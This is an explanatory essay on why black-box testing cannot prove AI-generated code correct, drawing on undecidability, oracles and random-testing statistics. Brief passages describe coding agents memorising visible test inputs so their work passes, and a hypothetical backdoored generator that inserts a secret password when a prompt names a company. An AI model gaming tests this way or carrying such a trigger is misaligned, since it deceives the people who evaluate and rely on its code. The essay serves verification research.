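# Limits of black-box testing for unwanted behaviour in AI code generators

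## What is tested and what a test can show

An AI code generator is a large language model that writes a program from a prompt, usually a request in ordinary English with some existing code attached. Evaluators usually judge the program by running it on chosen inputs and comparing its outputs with the expected ones. Software engineers call this black-box testing because the evaluator looks only at inputs and outputs. A white-box method also examines the program's code or, when the model itself is being tested, the model's internals.

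In black-box testing, one wrong output proves a program wrong, but a thousand right outputs prove it right only on those thousand inputs, and it may accept infinitely many others. Dijkstra (1970) concluded in *Notes on Structured Programming* that tests can reveal bugs but can never establish that there are none. His example was a machine at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2^54 possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. Hardware that does a billion multiplications per second could finish in about seven months, but processors now multiply 64-bit integers, and at that same speed the 2^128 cases would take about 10^22 years. Dijkstra's machine would perform almost none of its possible multiplications in its lifetime, but its users needed all of them to be right because nobody could know in advance which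 ones it would perform.

There are useful exceptions. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a passed test does settle the input it tried, and that a function with finitely many inputs can be proved correct by trying every one. For example, a date function that must work within 10,000 years of today has about 7.3 million dates to check, which a laptop can easily do if the function is fast. The problem arises when there are too many inputs to try and the evaluator still wants to draw a conclusion about all of them.

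### Two things under test

With a code generator this happens twice over. The generator is one object, and its inputs are prompts. Each program it writes is another object, with inputs of its own: numbers, files, web requests. Take the sentence "this generator never writes harmful code". Spelled out, it means:

*for every prompt, for every program the generator can return for that prompt, and for every input to that program, running the program on the input does no harm.*

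The middle clause is there because generators normally sample their answers, so one prompt can yield different programs on different occasions. In *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models*, which supplies several of the definitions below, Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani (2025) drew ten responses to each query, partly to measure how often a model succeeded, which a single response could not show.

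An evaluation with 500 prompts, one program per prompt and 20 inputs per program examines 10,000 combinations of prompt, program and input. A single bad combination is enough to disprove the claim that the generator never produces unwanted behaviour, but good results cannot prove it, however many there are, because the combinations tested are only a sample of those possible.

The difference between a claim about one program and a claim about all prompts matters because even a proof that one program is correct does not show that the generator's next program will be. Someone who can reliably check each program before running it does not need the claim about all prompts, and may be able to use a generator that often makes mistakes. If the generator writes and runs code unattended, its user needs either that claim or an automatic check in its place.

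### Deciding whether an output is right

To judge whether an output is wrong, an evaluator needs a specification, which is a statement of what a program must and must not do. It may be prose, a formula in logic, or a reference program, meaning another program that people already trust. Prose is the most common form and leaves the most gaps. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) give the example of a requirement that users of a document service can read only the documents they own. They note that this leaves open whether an administrator may read everything. Somebody has to decide that, because no test can settle it.

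A reference program leaves no such gaps, because its behaviour is defined on every input, even if it runs forever. The question is then whether the generated program is equivalent to the reference. Two programs are equivalent if, on every input, either both halt with the same output or both run forever. An input on which they behave differently is called a diverging input, and finding one proves that the programs are not equivalent. No single input can prove that they are equivalent, and no algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of programs.

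An oracle is whatever is used to judge whether an observed output is right or wrong. It can be a list of expected answers, a reference program or a person checking the output. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues compare real oracles with an imaginary one that always gives the right answer, which they note nobody has outside trivial cases. A wrong program can therefore pass its tests (a false accept) either because the inputs miss the fault or because they trigger it and the oracle approves the bad output. The oracle can also fail a right program (a false reject).

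The second route to a false accept deserves more attention now that models write tests as well as programs. *Nexus* (2025) reports a small exercise in which GPT-4.1-nano wrote tests for standard benchmark tasks and the researchers examined the incorrect ones by hand. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, 88.89% of the incorrect tests had a wrong expected output and only 11.11% had a faulty input. GPT-4.1-nano is a small, old model, so a current model's error rate may be far lower. But wrong expected outputs seem likely to remain more common than faulty inputs, because inventing an input is easier than working out the correct output.

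A model that reads the code before writing tests tends to write tests that record what the code does, so a test can pass because a bug is present. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) reviews earlier experiments on short functions in which the share of faults that tests detected fell from 25% to about 14% when the tests were based on faulty code.

Differential testing avoids part of this difficulty by giving the same input to two or more programs that ought to agree and comparing their outputs, so nobody has to know the right answer beforehand. McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, used it on C compilers. Machines could generate millions of tests, and people had to look only at the few that produced a difference. Such a difference may not be a bug, because the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler and two compilers can disagree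 while both obey it.

Differential testing suits code generators because one prompt can produce many programs to compare. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) builds on the idea that candidates which agree over many varied inputs are more likely to be right than those that differ from the majority. This is probably true, but the candidates come from one model given one prompt, and if the prompt is easy to misread, they may all share the same mistake. Sion and April cite a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which programs that people had written independently still tended to fail on the same inputs.

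Their own experiment gives some evidence of how much it helps to have tests written independently. A model built services that keep data between requests, and wrote tests for them. The programs were correct. The researchers then planted 46 faults across three services to see which tests would fail. A second model instance, working from the specification with no memory of building the services, wrote tests that caught more of the faults than the builder's tests did, but occasionally rejected correct code. Using a model from a different company brought no further improvement. Only three services were involved, but the result suggests that a correct program can pass all its tests even when those tests are too weak to catch the next mistake.

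### Two Fibonacci functions

Miceli Barone and colleagues illustrate a diverging input with two versions of the function that computes Fibonacci numbers (0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on, each the sum of the two before it). In Python they amount to this:

```python
def fib_p(n):
    if n <= 0: return 0
    if n == 1: return 1
    return fib_p(n - 1) + fib_p(n - 2)

def fib_q(n):
    if n == 0: return 0
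    if n == 1: return 1
    return fib_q(n - 1) + fib_q(n - 2)
```

Apart from their names, the functions differ only in that the first checks whether n is at most 0 and the second checks whether n equals 0. Both return 0 at 0 and 1 at 1. For any larger n, each adds its own values at n − 1 and n − 2, which are smaller but not negative, so by induction the functions agree on every non-negative integer. A tester who tried every value from 0 to 30, or any larger value, would see no difference.

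At n = −1, the first function returns 0. The second calls itself on ever lower numbers, starting with −2 and −3, so it never reaches either of the two values at which it could stop. On an ideal machine it would run forever. In practice, it exceeds Python's recursion limit and stops with an error, unless the tester's time limit runs out first.

So −1 is a diverging input, as is every other negative integer. A tester who drew integers at random from both sides of zero would therefore find the fault almost at once. Someone would miss it only by assuming that nobody asks for the minus-first Fibonacci number, which is a natural assumption.

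Whether the difference between the two functions is a fault depends on the specification or reference program. If the specification covers only non-negative integers, both functions are correct. If the first function is the reference program, the second is wrong. If the specification requires an error message for negative numbers, the first is wrong, and the second produces an error only by accident, which a lax oracle might accept as correct.

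Time limits can also make a function that halts look like one that runs forever. At n = 40 each function makes over 300 million calls, so a tester who waits only a few seconds will probably have to stop both, even though both would have halted. A test can show only that a function did not finish in the time allowed, which does not prove that it would run forever.

A white-box check of this pair takes less than a minute. The functions differ only in one comparison, and the two versions of it disagree exactly when n is negative. Dijkstra hoped for this benefit from looking inside a mechanism. *On the reliability of programs* describes studying a mechanism's structure until one can argue that if certain cases work, all the others must too. It is harder to say how far such reasoning extends beyond four-line functions.

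### Four kinds of unwanted behaviour

The simplest kind of unwanted behaviour is a wrong output on an ordinary input. One function in the experiments of Miceli Barone and colleagues finds the stretch of a list with the largest sum and returns its length. A model made a variant by deleting the line that resets the running total when it drops below zero. The two versions agree on lists without negative numbers, but on the list −5, 4, 3 the original returns 2 and the variant returns 1.

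Insecure behaviour is harder to catch because the input that matters comes from someone who is looking for it. Suppose the document service described earlier returns the right file whenever users ask for their own. It passes every test of normal use, but a user who enters another user's document number in the request gets that document. Sion and April list several routes that a tester would have to try, including search, page-by-page listing and export, and any of these could leak documents even if direct requests are safe. An attacker needs only one route that leaks, however rarely honest users come across the flaw.

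A program may also pass the tests without meeting the specification. For example, a generator asked for a sorting function and shown three lists with their sorted versions could return a program that stores those three answers and gives back an empty list for any other input. Sion and April cite work by Zhao and colleagues in which coding agents (models that write, run and repair code in a loop) produced implementations that memorised test inputs. If the loop ends when the visible tests pass, any program that passes will end it, and far more programs pass those tests than meet the specification. Tests that the generator has never seen are the obvious remedy, and they work well against a crude lookup table.

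The remaining kind is in the generator rather than in any one program. A trigger is a feature of the prompt that switches a model to different behaviour. For example, a generator might write a sound login check unless the prompt mentions a particular company, in which case it adds a second, secret password. Programs written for prompts without that name are fine, so an evaluator could test them thoroughly and still learn nothing about the programs that contain the password.

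Miceli Barone and colleagues also describe a similar trigger in an ordinary program, which is the clearest example of how well a condition can be hidden from outside testing. The program computes a cryptographic hash of its input, a kind of fingerprint that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. If the hash equals one stored value, the program returns "Bananas". Otherwise it behaves normally. The programmer chose the secret input first and stored its hash. A tester without the secret would have to guess, and brute-force guessing would take longer than the age of the universe. Anyone who reads the code can see the odd branch immediately, but still can't tell which input triggers it.

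### Inputs that tests leave fixed

A program's input includes what the tester types in and anything else it reads that can change what it does, such as the clock, the files on the disk, the version of a library and the kind of processor. Barr and colleagues define a test so that its stimuli include database contents and platform settings as well as the values the tester supplies. Hoffman (1998), in *A Taxonomy for Test Oracles*, observes that even thorough test plans seldom specify these environmental inputs. When McKeeman began to vary the compilers' option flags as well as the programs he fed them, the first test exposed a bug in one compiler, which could not compile its own header files.

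Such a fault went unnoticed for years in a set of Python scripts that chemists used to process calculated NMR shifts, which help to identify the structure of a molecule. Bhandari Neupane, Neupane and colleagues found that the results depended on the operating system. According to Computing's *Programming error in a particular set of Python scripts may have affected hundreds of studies*, the same calculation gave 173.2 on Windows 10 and on one version of macOS, 172.7 on a later macOS and 172.4 on Ubuntu Linux. The scripts got a list of files from the operating system and relied on the order of that list, which not every system guarantees. Chemistry World reported that publications had cited the code more than 150 times, though some of them may not have used it.

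People wrote those scripts, but a test suite would have given the same results if a model had written them. A test that expected 173.2 would have passed every time on a Windows 10 machine. Running tests in a sealed, standard environment is good practice for other reasons, but it makes such faults even harder to detect, because it makes results repeatable by keeping the clock, the files and the machine the same. A program that reads the computer's name could even behave well on the test server and badly everywhere else.

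A passed test means that this program, on this input, in this environment, produced an output that this oracle accepted. Tools for differential testing often reduce many such results to one number. *DIFUZZI* (2026) runs a generated program against a reference program on, by default, 1,000 distinct inputs or for 60 seconds, whichever comes first. A perfect score of 1 means that no input it tried revealed a difference between the two. Sion and April would prefer no overall score, since there is not yet an empirical basis for combining such different kinds of evidence. They propose a report that covers each requirement separately and lists what was not verified. In their example, a payment service charges twice after a timeout, and the report records this as a violation. It lists retries that reach several servers at once as "not verified" because the test environment could not reproduce them.

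That is an honest report, but an evaluator usually has to say more than which boxes remain empty. People want to know whether to run the program on untested inputs, or to use the generator on prompts that nobody has written yet. The evaluator has to decide what can be claimed about those inputs and prompts after every test has passed.

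## Why no general procedure can decide equivalence

No tool can correctly decide, for every generated program and reference program, whether the two are equivalent, so an evaluator who cannot try every input cannot always use one instead. The reason goes back to the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm answers this correctly in every case, which is what "undecidable" means.

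### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Suppose somebody had written a function `halts(a, i)` that always returned the right answer for program `a` on input `i`. Programs are text, so one program can be the input of another, or of itself. Anybody could then write this:

```python
def contrary(a):
    if halts(a, a):
        while True: pass
    return 0
```

Suppose `contrary` is run on its own text. If it halts, then `halts` returned True and `contrary` went into an endless loop, so it does not halt. If it runs forever, then `halts` returned False and `contrary` returned 0, so it does halt. Both cases are contradictory, so nobody can write `halts`.

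Henry Rice extended this in his 1951 thesis to almost every question about a program's behaviour. Chapman and Williams (2021) state his result in *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds*: every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable. A property is semantic if it depends only on what the program returns for each input and on which inputs it runs forever, not on how the code is written. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. For example, "returns the square of its input" is semantic, but "contains a while loop" is a property of the code's text, so a text search can check it.

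No tool can decide whether an arbitrary program squares its input, because such a tool would also solve the halting problem. For any program A and input n, we can write a program t that first runs A on n, ignores the result, and then returns the square of t's own input. If A halts on n, t computes squares; otherwise, t never returns anything. Deciding whether t computes squares would therefore decide whether A halts on n. The same argument shows that no tool can decide whether an arbitrary program is equivalent to a given reference program, or whether it returns the stored password on some input.

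### Programs that always halt

Equivalence remains undecidable even if every program in question is total, meaning that it halts on every input. A company therefore couldn't make equivalence decidable by banning programs that might run forever, even though that is the only way t goes wrong.

Take any total program P that maps whole numbers from 0 upwards to whole numbers, along with any program A and input n, and define Q like this:

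```python
def Q(x):
    if halts_within(A, n, x):
        return P(x) + 1
    return P(x)
```

The function `halts_within` runs A on n for at most x steps and returns whether A has stopped by then. This takes finite time, and P always halts, so Q always halts too. If A never halts on n, Q returns the same result as P on every input. If A halts after 5,000 steps, the two programs agree on every input below 5,000 and differ on every input from 5,000 up. So Q is equivalent to P exactly when A never halts on n, and an algorithm that could decide equivalence for programs that always halt would also decide the halting problem.

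Suppose, for example, that A searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and halts if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted since 1742, is that no such number exists. Mathematicians have checked every even number up to 4 × 10^18 without finding one. Since A spends at least one step on each number, P and Q agree on every input up to 10^18. Although Q is only a few lines longer than P and A together, proving that P and Q agree on all inputs would prove Goldbach's conjecture, and finding an input where they differ would refute it.

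For any particular equivalence checker, a variation on Q produces a wrong answer. Suppose a function `same` takes two programs and always halts with a yes or a no. A program can obtain its own text (Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees this), so Q can pass P and itself to `same`, then return P(x) + 1 if the answer is yes and P(x) if it is no. Either answer is therefore wrong. Miceli Barone and colleagues call results of this kind the "full-employment theorem", a name taken from a compiler textbook. If one model writes program variants and another judges whether they are equivalent, the judge cannot be perfect, so there are always more variants it would misjudge.

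### Confirming a difference

A tester can search for a difference between two total programs by comparing their outputs at 0, 1, 2 and so on. The search eventually finds an input on which they differ if there is one, but otherwise it runs forever and the tester never learns that the programs are equivalent. Inequivalence of total programs is therefore semi-decidable, meaning that an algorithm can confirm every inequivalent pair but may run forever on equivalent ones. Equivalence of total programs is not even semi-decidable. If an algorithm could confirm every equivalent pair, a tester could run it alongside the search for a difference and wait for one of them to finish. This would decide equivalence for total programs, which no algorithm can do.

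No general method can work out how far to search for an input on which P and Q diverge. In the construction above, the lowest such input is the number of steps A takes to halt. A method that computed a safe stopping point from P and Q would therefore also give a time limit within which A must halt if it ever does. That would solve the halting problem, which is undecidable.

The search is harder when programs may run forever, because a tester who starts with input 0 could get stuck there. The usual remedy is dovetailing. The tester runs both programs for one step on input 0, then for two steps on inputs 0 and 1, then for three steps on inputs 0, 1 and 2, and so on, so that every input eventually gets enough steps for both programs to finish if they ever do. Dovetailing eventually finds any input on which both programs halt with different outputs. It cannot confirm a difference where one program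 halts and the other runs forever, because the tester cannot tell whether the program still running will halt later. The two Fibonacci functions differ in this way at −1 on an ideal machine, though in that case reading the code reveals the difference.

No general method can confirm every difference between two programs. Let P return 0 on every input, and let Q do the same, except that on input 0 it first runs a program A on an input n. P and Q differ exactly when A never halts on n, so a method that could confirm every such difference could confirm every case of non-halting. Running a program until it stops confirms that it halts, so the two methods together would decide the halting problem.

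Miceli Barone and colleagues prove a stronger result. Their evaluator knows from the start that the two programs are inequivalent and has only to name a diverging input. For total programs, that knowledge guarantees that the search will end. Their Theorem 1 is that for programs in general, no algorithm succeeds on every inequivalent pair. The proof builds these two programs from an arbitrary A and n (the published listing leaves out the `return` in the last line):

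```python
def P_star(x):
    if x == 0:
        A(n)
        return 1
    while True: pass

def Q_star(x):
    if x == 0: return 1
    return P_star(x - 1)
```

The only work is to follow each program through both cases:

| Input | P_star if A halts on n | Q_star if A halts on n | P_star if A never halts | Q_star if A never halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | runs forever | 1 |
| 1 | runs forever | 1 | runs forever | runs forever |
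| 2 or more | runs forever | runs forever | runs forever | runs forever |

The programs differ on exactly one input, which is 1 if A halts on n and 0 if it never halts. Because they are inequivalent in both cases, knowing in advance that they are inequivalent does not help the evaluator find that input. An algorithm that could always find an input on which the programs differ would therefore reveal whether A halts on n.

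In this proof, one program halts at the diverging input and the other does not. The paper also states that inequivalence is semi-decidable and that a diverging input takes little computation to check. This is true of total programs, and of any programs run under a time limit, because every run then ends and "timed out" counts as one more possible output, but it is not true of programs in general. It does fit the paper's experiments, which stopped each run after a randomly chosen limit of between 2.5 and 5.5 seconds. The paper adds that a time limit does not make prediction easy. Running a program for that long shows whether it finishes within the limit, but no checker can always give the answer within the same limit.

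### A wrong program for every set of tests

Another limit on testing has nothing to do with halting. Choose any finite set T of test inputs and any total reference program P, and consider the following:

```python
def R(x):
    if x in T: return P(x)
    return P(x) + 1
```

R passes every test in T and is wrong on every other input. This holds even where equivalence is decidable, such as for a function with only a thousand inputs, as long as T omits at least one. R doesn't need to call P, since it could store the answers for T, as the fake sorting function in the previous section did.

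The order in which the program and the tests are chosen matters, because the wrong program R depends on the test set T. If the wrong program comes first, at least one input exposes it, and a tester may be lucky or clever enough to choose that input. But no finite set of tests chosen in advance exposes every wrong program, unless it includes every possible input.

In the 1970s researchers looked for a rule that would say when a set of tests was good enough. Zhu, Hall and May (1997), in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, describe two requirements that Goodenough and Gerhart proposed for such a rule. A rule is reliable if all test sets that satisfy it give the same verdict on a program. It is valid if, for every error in a program, some test set that satisfies the rule reveals that error. If a rule met both requirements, passing one test set that satisfied it would prove a program correct.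 Zhu and colleagues credit Howden (1976) with finding that no computable rule meets both, after which the field turned to practical approximations.

One such approximation is coverage, which requires the tests to run every statement in the program at least once. It works well for R, because the last line runs only on inputs outside T, and any of those exposes the fault. It is much less useful for the Goldbach version of Q, because a coverage tool would report that no test had reached the line that returns P(x) + 1, but the tester would have no way of knowing whether any input could reach it.

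If R stores the answers it needs, it grows with the number of tests, so a tester who knew that a program was small might be able to rule out such cheats. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, examine how far a size limit helps. They study threshold circuits that take n bits and return one bit. These are networks of gates that each output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a set level. Suppose the tester knows that the circuit has at most s gates. A certificate for a function is a set of inputs and correct outputs such that any circuit within this limit that matches them all is correct on every input. For some functions, the size of the certificate grows only polynomially with n.

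The paper then raises the limit by one gate. The extra gate can detect one particular input and feed the output gate a weight large enough to override everything else. So for each of the 2^n inputs there is now a circuit, no deeper than before, that is wrong on that input and right on all the others. A certificate has to rule out all of these circuits, and each test rules out only one, so the tester must try all 2^n inputs. With 64 input bits, that is about 1.8 × 10^19 tests. The result applies to every function that the smaller circuits could compute, including those that had small certificates under the old limit.

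Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove the same for a simplified Transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models. One more attention head (a component that combines information from different positions in the input) and six more numbers in the internal representation at each position are enough. Tolerating a few mistakes does not help much, because the certificate is still exponentially large if the number of mistakes allowed grows only polynomially with n. Allowing a fixed fraction of inputs to be wrong is a much weaker guarantee than it sounds, since one millionth of all 64-bit inputs is about 18 trillion.

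These theorems are about wrong functions that a slightly larger circuit or network could compute, but training may hardly ever produce one. The paper therefore also reports an experiment that trained Transformers to recognise correct binary additions, with supervision of the intermediate steps. Some of the models made no errors in extensive training and validation checks but then made errors on a large held-out test set, and different models often failed on different inputs. So training can produce wrong models that pass a lot of tests, at least on this task, which is very different from writing software.

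### What reading the code adds

Reading the code exposes the "Bananas" branch, which tests would almost certainly miss. But if an algorithm has to work on every program, reading the code lets it do surprisingly little more than it could by only running it.

The Rice–Shapiro theorem applies to programs that may run forever. If an algorithm can read a program's code and confirm a semantic property whenever the program has it, then finitely many of the program's inputs and outputs are enough to establish that property. Somebody could therefore have confirmed it by running the program without looking at the code. "Returns 7 on some input" is one such property. No algorithm can confirm "never returns a negative number" whenever it holds, because whatever outputs a tester has seen, some other program produces all of them and then returns −1 on another input. The same is true of "is equivalent to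 P" if P halts on every input, since no finite list of outputs determines what happens on the remaining inputs.

Access to the code helps slightly more when programs are total. *On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute* (Hoyrup and Rojas, 2018) compares an algorithm that receives a function as an endless list of values with one that receives a program for it. Hoyrup and Rojas explain that if the algorithm must always answer yes or no, a theorem from the late 1950s shows that having the program gives no advantage over just running it. If the algorithm only has to confirm the "yes" cases, the program sometimes does help, as Friedberg showed with an example in 1958.

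Number all possible programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, with shorter ones first. A function has Friedberg's property if it is zero everywhere. It also has the property if it is zero on inputs 0 to k and non-zero at k + 1, and some program numbered k or lower gives the same values up to and including k + 1. A tester who sees only outputs, and has seen a million zeros, cannot confirm this, because the next output could be a number that no low-numbered program produces. A tester who has the program knows its number, say p, and runs it on inputs 0 to p. If every output is zero, the property holds. Either the zeros continue forever or this very program is the low-numbered one that the definition requires. (If a non-zero output appears earlier, the tester searches the lower-numbered programs for a match.)

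The tester used only the code's number, a measure of its length, to determine when to stop testing. Hoyrup and Rojas prove that, in a wide range of settings, a general method can use a program only to obtain the values of the function it computes and an upper limit on the function's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that computes it. They find exceptions only for tasks where the answer is a much more complicated object than a yes or a no.

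Knowing the length is not enough to confirm equivalence. The P and Q construction shows that no general algorithm can confirm it, even with the full text of both programs.

Reading code is still useful despite these theorems, which cover methods that handle every program and give the same verdict on any two programs that behave alike. The white-box check of the two Fibonacci functions does neither, because it relies on their texts being almost identical. It is a proof for that pair, but it would not help with two Fibonacci functions written in completely different ways.

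### Finite machines and the Black-Box Hypothesis

Turing's proof assumes a machine with unlimited memory. Real computers have a fixed amount, so halting and equivalence are decidable for them in principle, and the obstacle is the number of cases. A machine with m bits of memory and no outside input has at most 2^m states. If it runs for more steps than that, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. But one kilobyte of memory already has 2^8192 states, or about 10^2466. The same applies to language models, which are also finite. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can receive 10^5000 different prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens.

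Reading the code might still be much faster than trying every case. Researchers study this question with Boolean circuits, which take n bits and always halt, so a table of 2^n outputs describes everything a circuit does. To compare two circuits, one can join them into a third that outputs 1 when their outputs differ and 0 otherwise. The two are equivalent exactly when the third never outputs 1. The problem of determining whether a circuit ever outputs 1 is called Circuit Satisfiability.

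According to Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues in *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (2017), someone who can only run a circuit with n input bits needs a number of tries proportional to 2^n to solve Circuit Satisfiability in the worst case, even with random choices. Nobody has proved a comparable minimum for someone who can read the circuit. But most researchers believe the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (2011), and if it is right, the problem takes at least 2^(αn) steps for some constant α above zero. Reading the circuit could still help a great deal. If α were one half, a problem with 64 input bits might take about 4 billion steps, which a computer can do in seconds, compared with 1.8 × 10^19 tries for someone who can only run the circuit.

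In 2001, Barak and six colleagues proposed a much more pessimistic view, the Black-Box Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, if an algorithm can efficiently decide a semantic property of circuits by reading them, then an algorithm can also efficiently decide it by running them, knowing only a limit on their size. "Efficiently" means in polynomial time, with random choices allowed. They first called the hypothesis a scaled-down Rice's theorem.

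The hypothesis is still open. A proof is unlikely soon, because it would also settle the most famous unsolved problem in computer science by showing that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. There is some evidence against the hypothesis. Assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), Barak and his colleagues disproved a variant in which the algorithm has to be right only about circuits from a promised family. They used special circuits whose code reveals information that running them does not. Disproving the original hypothesis may be difficult too. Impagliazzo and colleagues show that counterexamples of several natural kinds would give a faster method for Circuit Satisfiability than any now known, and they conjecture that the hypothesis is false only if Circuit Satisfiability is fairly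 easy.

Chapman and Williams proved the hypothesis for some very weak classes of code analyser, such as AC0 circuits, which have a fixed number of layers of simple logic gates however long the input is. No AC0 circuit can decide any non-trivial semantic property of an arbitrary circuit from its description. The proof shows that an AC0 circuit that could do so could also compute a function that AC0 circuits are known to be unable to compute. But AC0 circuits cannot even determine whether their input contains an odd number of ones, so this result is little guide to what a modern verification tool can do.

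For software, the disproof of the variant seems more relevant than the open question. Evaluators receive programs that a person or a model wrote for a purpose, usually with meaningful names and familiar patterns, rather than arbitrary circuits. If a method works well on those programs, its failure on strange circuits may be acceptable.

### What undecidability leaves possible

According to *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), Rice's theorem rules out a machine that decides the property for every function, but leaves open whether a machine can decide it for a particular one. The theorem therefore does not mean that nobody can prove a program correct, as people sometimes assume. For example, induction showed that the two Fibonacci functions are equal on all non-negative integers, an infinite set of inputs. Even the P and Q construction is easy to decide for some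 choices of A. If A is the line `while True: pass`, then A never halts, so Q is equivalent to P.

For any set of axioms that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can check, some equivalent pairs of total programs cannot be proved equivalent. If every equivalent pair had a proof, a computer could search through all possible proofs while also trying inputs, and it would eventually find either a proof or an input on which the programs differ. It would then decide equivalence, which no general procedure can do. Few such pairs seem likely to occur in a payroll system, although a mathematician's code could easily contain a problem like Goldbach's conjecture.

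No equivalence checker can cover every program, always return an answer and never be wrong. Test suites do the first two but are sometimes wrong. A checker that is never wrong must either exclude some programs or sometimes return no answer.

One way to make equivalence decidable is to restrict the language. Equivalence is decidable for programs with a fixed, finite number of states and for loop-free arithmetic on fixed-width numbers, but banning endless loops is not enough, as P and Q show. Ordinary type systems use a similar restriction to guarantee a simpler property. They reject any program whose types they cannot establish, including some that would have run correctly, so that no accepted program has a type error. A bounded equivalence check keeps the whole language but proves only that two programs agree on all inputs up to a stated size, or for a stated number of loop steps.

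A tool may also answer "unknown", which makes it possible for every definite answer it gives to be right, on any program in any language. Such a tool could still be useless, since one that always answered "unknown" would never be wrong. Only experiments can show how often a tool gives a definite answer on the programs people actually write.

The remaining way is to require a proof along with the code. Finding a proof may be arbitrarily hard, but a computer can check one mechanically by confirming that each step follows from the ones before. Whoever wrote the program, possibly the generator, has to find the proof. The evaluator rejects any program that lacks a valid proof, perhaps wrongly. A wrong rejection matters less with a code generator than with a human programmer, because the evaluator can ask the generator for another program.

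## How much a run of passed random tests proves

Most generated programs come without a proof of correctness, so an evaluator often has only a run of passed tests as evidence. If the evaluator drew the test inputs at random, a short calculation gives an upper bound on how often the program is wrong.

Suppose a program gives wrong outputs on a fraction d of its inputs. A single random input misses the fault with probability 1 − d. If the evaluator draws m inputs independently, they all miss it with probability (1 − d)^m:

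| Share of inputs that fail (d) | 300 tests all pass | 2,995 tests all pass | 1 million tests all pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.9% | less than 1 in 10^13 | practically never |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | just under 5% | practically never |
| 1 in a million | 99.97% | 99.7% | 37% |

After 2,995 passes, an evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate d is below 0.001. In general, m passes give 95% confidence that d is below about 3/m, so claiming a rate below one in a million takes about three million passes.

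A billion random tests would have only about a 5 in 10^11 chance of finding a single bad input among 2^64. At a billion tests per second, an evaluator would need about 1,750 years for a 95% chance of finding it, whereas trying every input once would take about 585 years. Random testing is slower because it repeats inputs.

"95% confidence" means that a program with d of 0.001 or more would pass all the tests less than 5% of the time. It is not the chance that a program that passed is good, which also depends on how many of the programs were faulty to begin with. Suppose a code generator writes 1,000 programs, of which 100 are correct and 900 fail on one input in 1,000. After 2,995 tests each, all the correct programs and about 45 of the faulty ones have passed, so nearly a third of the programs that passed are faulty. If the generator had written 900 correct programs and 100 faulty ones,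 about half a percent of the programs that passed would be faulty.

The calculation also assumes that the program was finished before anyone drew the inputs. The wrong program R in the previous section passes any tests its writer knows in advance. The calculation therefore doesn't apply when a coding agent keeps revising a program until it passes a fixed set of 2,995 tests. Drawing new inputs for each attempt helps, but about five of every 100 programs that fail on one input in 1,000 will still pass.

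### Whether a few hundred tests are enough

Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025) argue in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* that a few hundred random tests are enough in practice, because most real defects, such as off-by-one errors and mishandled edge cases, affect a sizeable share of inputs. The table supports this if "sizeable" means one input in 100, since 300 tests then expose the defect 95% of the time. If it means one in 1,000, the tests miss the defect about three times in four.

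Functional clustering has models generate many programs for the same task, runs them all on the same inputs and groups those with identical outputs. It returns a program from the largest group if that group contains a large enough share of the programs, and otherwise gives no answer. The researchers tested it on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style programming problems, with 50 programs per task from each of two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku. The share of returned answers that were wrong fell from about 65% to 2%, and the method answered 36.8% of the tasks. With a stricter threshold, it gave no wrong answers but answered only 15.6% of the tasks.

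That is a big improvement, but 15.6% of the 212 tasks in scope is only 33 answers. By the same formula, 33 right answers with no errors give 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 9%. Even that bound is optimistic, because the researchers chose the threshold after seeing which answers were wrong.

The formula does not strictly apply to the test inputs either, because GPT-4o wrote them. The chance of missing a defect could be higher than (1 − d)^m if the model keeps producing similar short lists, or lower if it chooses the empty list and negative numbers that a random draw would seldom include. Ravuri and Amarasinghe list hidden edge cases among the method's limitations.

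The best evidence against the optimistic view comes from GPU kernels, small graphics-processor programs that do much of the arithmetic in neural networks. KernelBench, the standard benchmark, checks a generated kernel by differential testing against a reference program. According to *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026), KernelBench uses five random inputs, all of the same shape (array dimensions). That is far fewer than a few hundred, though each input can hold millions of numbers and produce many outputs to compare.

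Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026), in *The Output-Space Hypothesis*, examined 6,988 AI-written solutions that had passed this check. They found that 600 (8.6%) were wrong and showed that 1,646 were correct at every output position, leaving 4,742 undecided. Their tool, DIRIGO, picks one number in the output and works backwards to every input number that can affect it. It then writes that output number as a formula for each program and asks a solver whether any input values make the two formulas differ. The tool relies on the hypothesis that a bug may appear on very few inputs but usually affects many output positions when it does. It found 97.3% of the bugs within two minutes.

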